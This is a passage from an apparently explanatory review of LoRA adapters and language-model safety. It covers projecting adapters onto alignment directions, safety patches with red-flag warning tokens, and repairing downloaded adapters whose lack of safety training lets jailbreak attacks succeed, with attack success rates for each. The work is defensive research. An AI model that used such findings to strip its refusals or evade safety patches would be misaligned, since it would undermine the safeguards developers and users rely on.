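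This looks inconsistent with the keeping test, in which the alignment directions preserved harmful behavior as well as skill. The choice of skill may explain some of the difference. Alignment training had already taught the models to follow instructions, so its directions may suit that task. Shrinking an adapter in any direction could also make it less harmful, so Lee and colleagues compared projecting the adapter onto the alignment directions with simply shrinking it by the same amount. Projection restored more refusals than shrinking did after ordinary harmful training, but it did no better when the attacker had prepared for such repairs.

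Results can also depend on the model. In tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Safe LoRA, an older method that projects adapters onto the alignment directions, left attack success at 62.12% on Llama-3.2-3B but reduced it from 48.85% to 4.04% on Gemma-3-4B.

So the evidence supports the claim that small changes to the weights can remove, restore or strengthen refusals in several models, but it supports much more weakly the claim that safety has its own separate and stable set of directions.

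### Adapters as safety patches

Being able to remove an adapter also helps developers maintain it. For example, a developer could ship the jailbreak training of Mou and colleagues as a safety patch for a hosted model. If the patch made the model refuse too much, the developer could withdraw it or replace it with a new version trained from the same base, leaving no trace of the old one in the weights.

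An adapter also makes it easier to audit what safety training did. An auditor can run the same prompts with the adapter on and off, and attribute every difference to the adapter. Full fine-tuning allows the same comparison, but requires a second complete model.

A stored patch can also restore safety that later training has damaged. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) describes a LoRA module that makes Llama3.2-3B insert a special warning token when it starts to write something harmful. After someone fine-tunes the model, the developer can add the module again, more than once if necessary. Adding it twice changes the weights as much as doubling its multiplier. The developer also has to choose how likely the token must be to count as a warning. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but flags more harmless ones.

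A small patch might work partly because later training leaves much of the original safety in place. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well three chat models predicted harmful text before and after training on harmless instructions. The before and after losses on individual examples had a correlation of at least 0.99 for LoRA and between 0.85 and 0.99 for full fine-tuning. The correlations were much lower for other kinds of text. This fits the idea that safety training persists despite the changed behaviour, but the correlations measure predictions rather than refusals. They could also be high simply because the new training contained little harmful text.

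Patches are harder to design for adapters that other people have trained. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) compare downloading an adapter to installing software from an unknown supplier. They added adapters for subjects such as medicine and law to pretrained models that had never learned to refuse. Attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time on average, compared with 1.4% for matching adapters whose training data included safety examples.

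They then calculated the change that would turn each unsafe adapter into its safe counterpart. The changes for different subjects were almost at right angles, which suggests that one fixed patch won't repair every adapter. This is also evidence against a single shared safety direction, though changes in different directions can still have similar effects on behaviour.

Arazzi and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the correction from an adapter's weights. The corrections reduced average attack success from about 70% to 13% and preserved 88% of the adapters' specialist knowledge. The method also worked on 12 of 14 adapters downloaded from a public site. The user needs no training data, but someone must train a separate repair network for each base model. The results cover adapters whose publishers were careless or deliberately left out safety training, but not adapters designed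 to defeat the repair.
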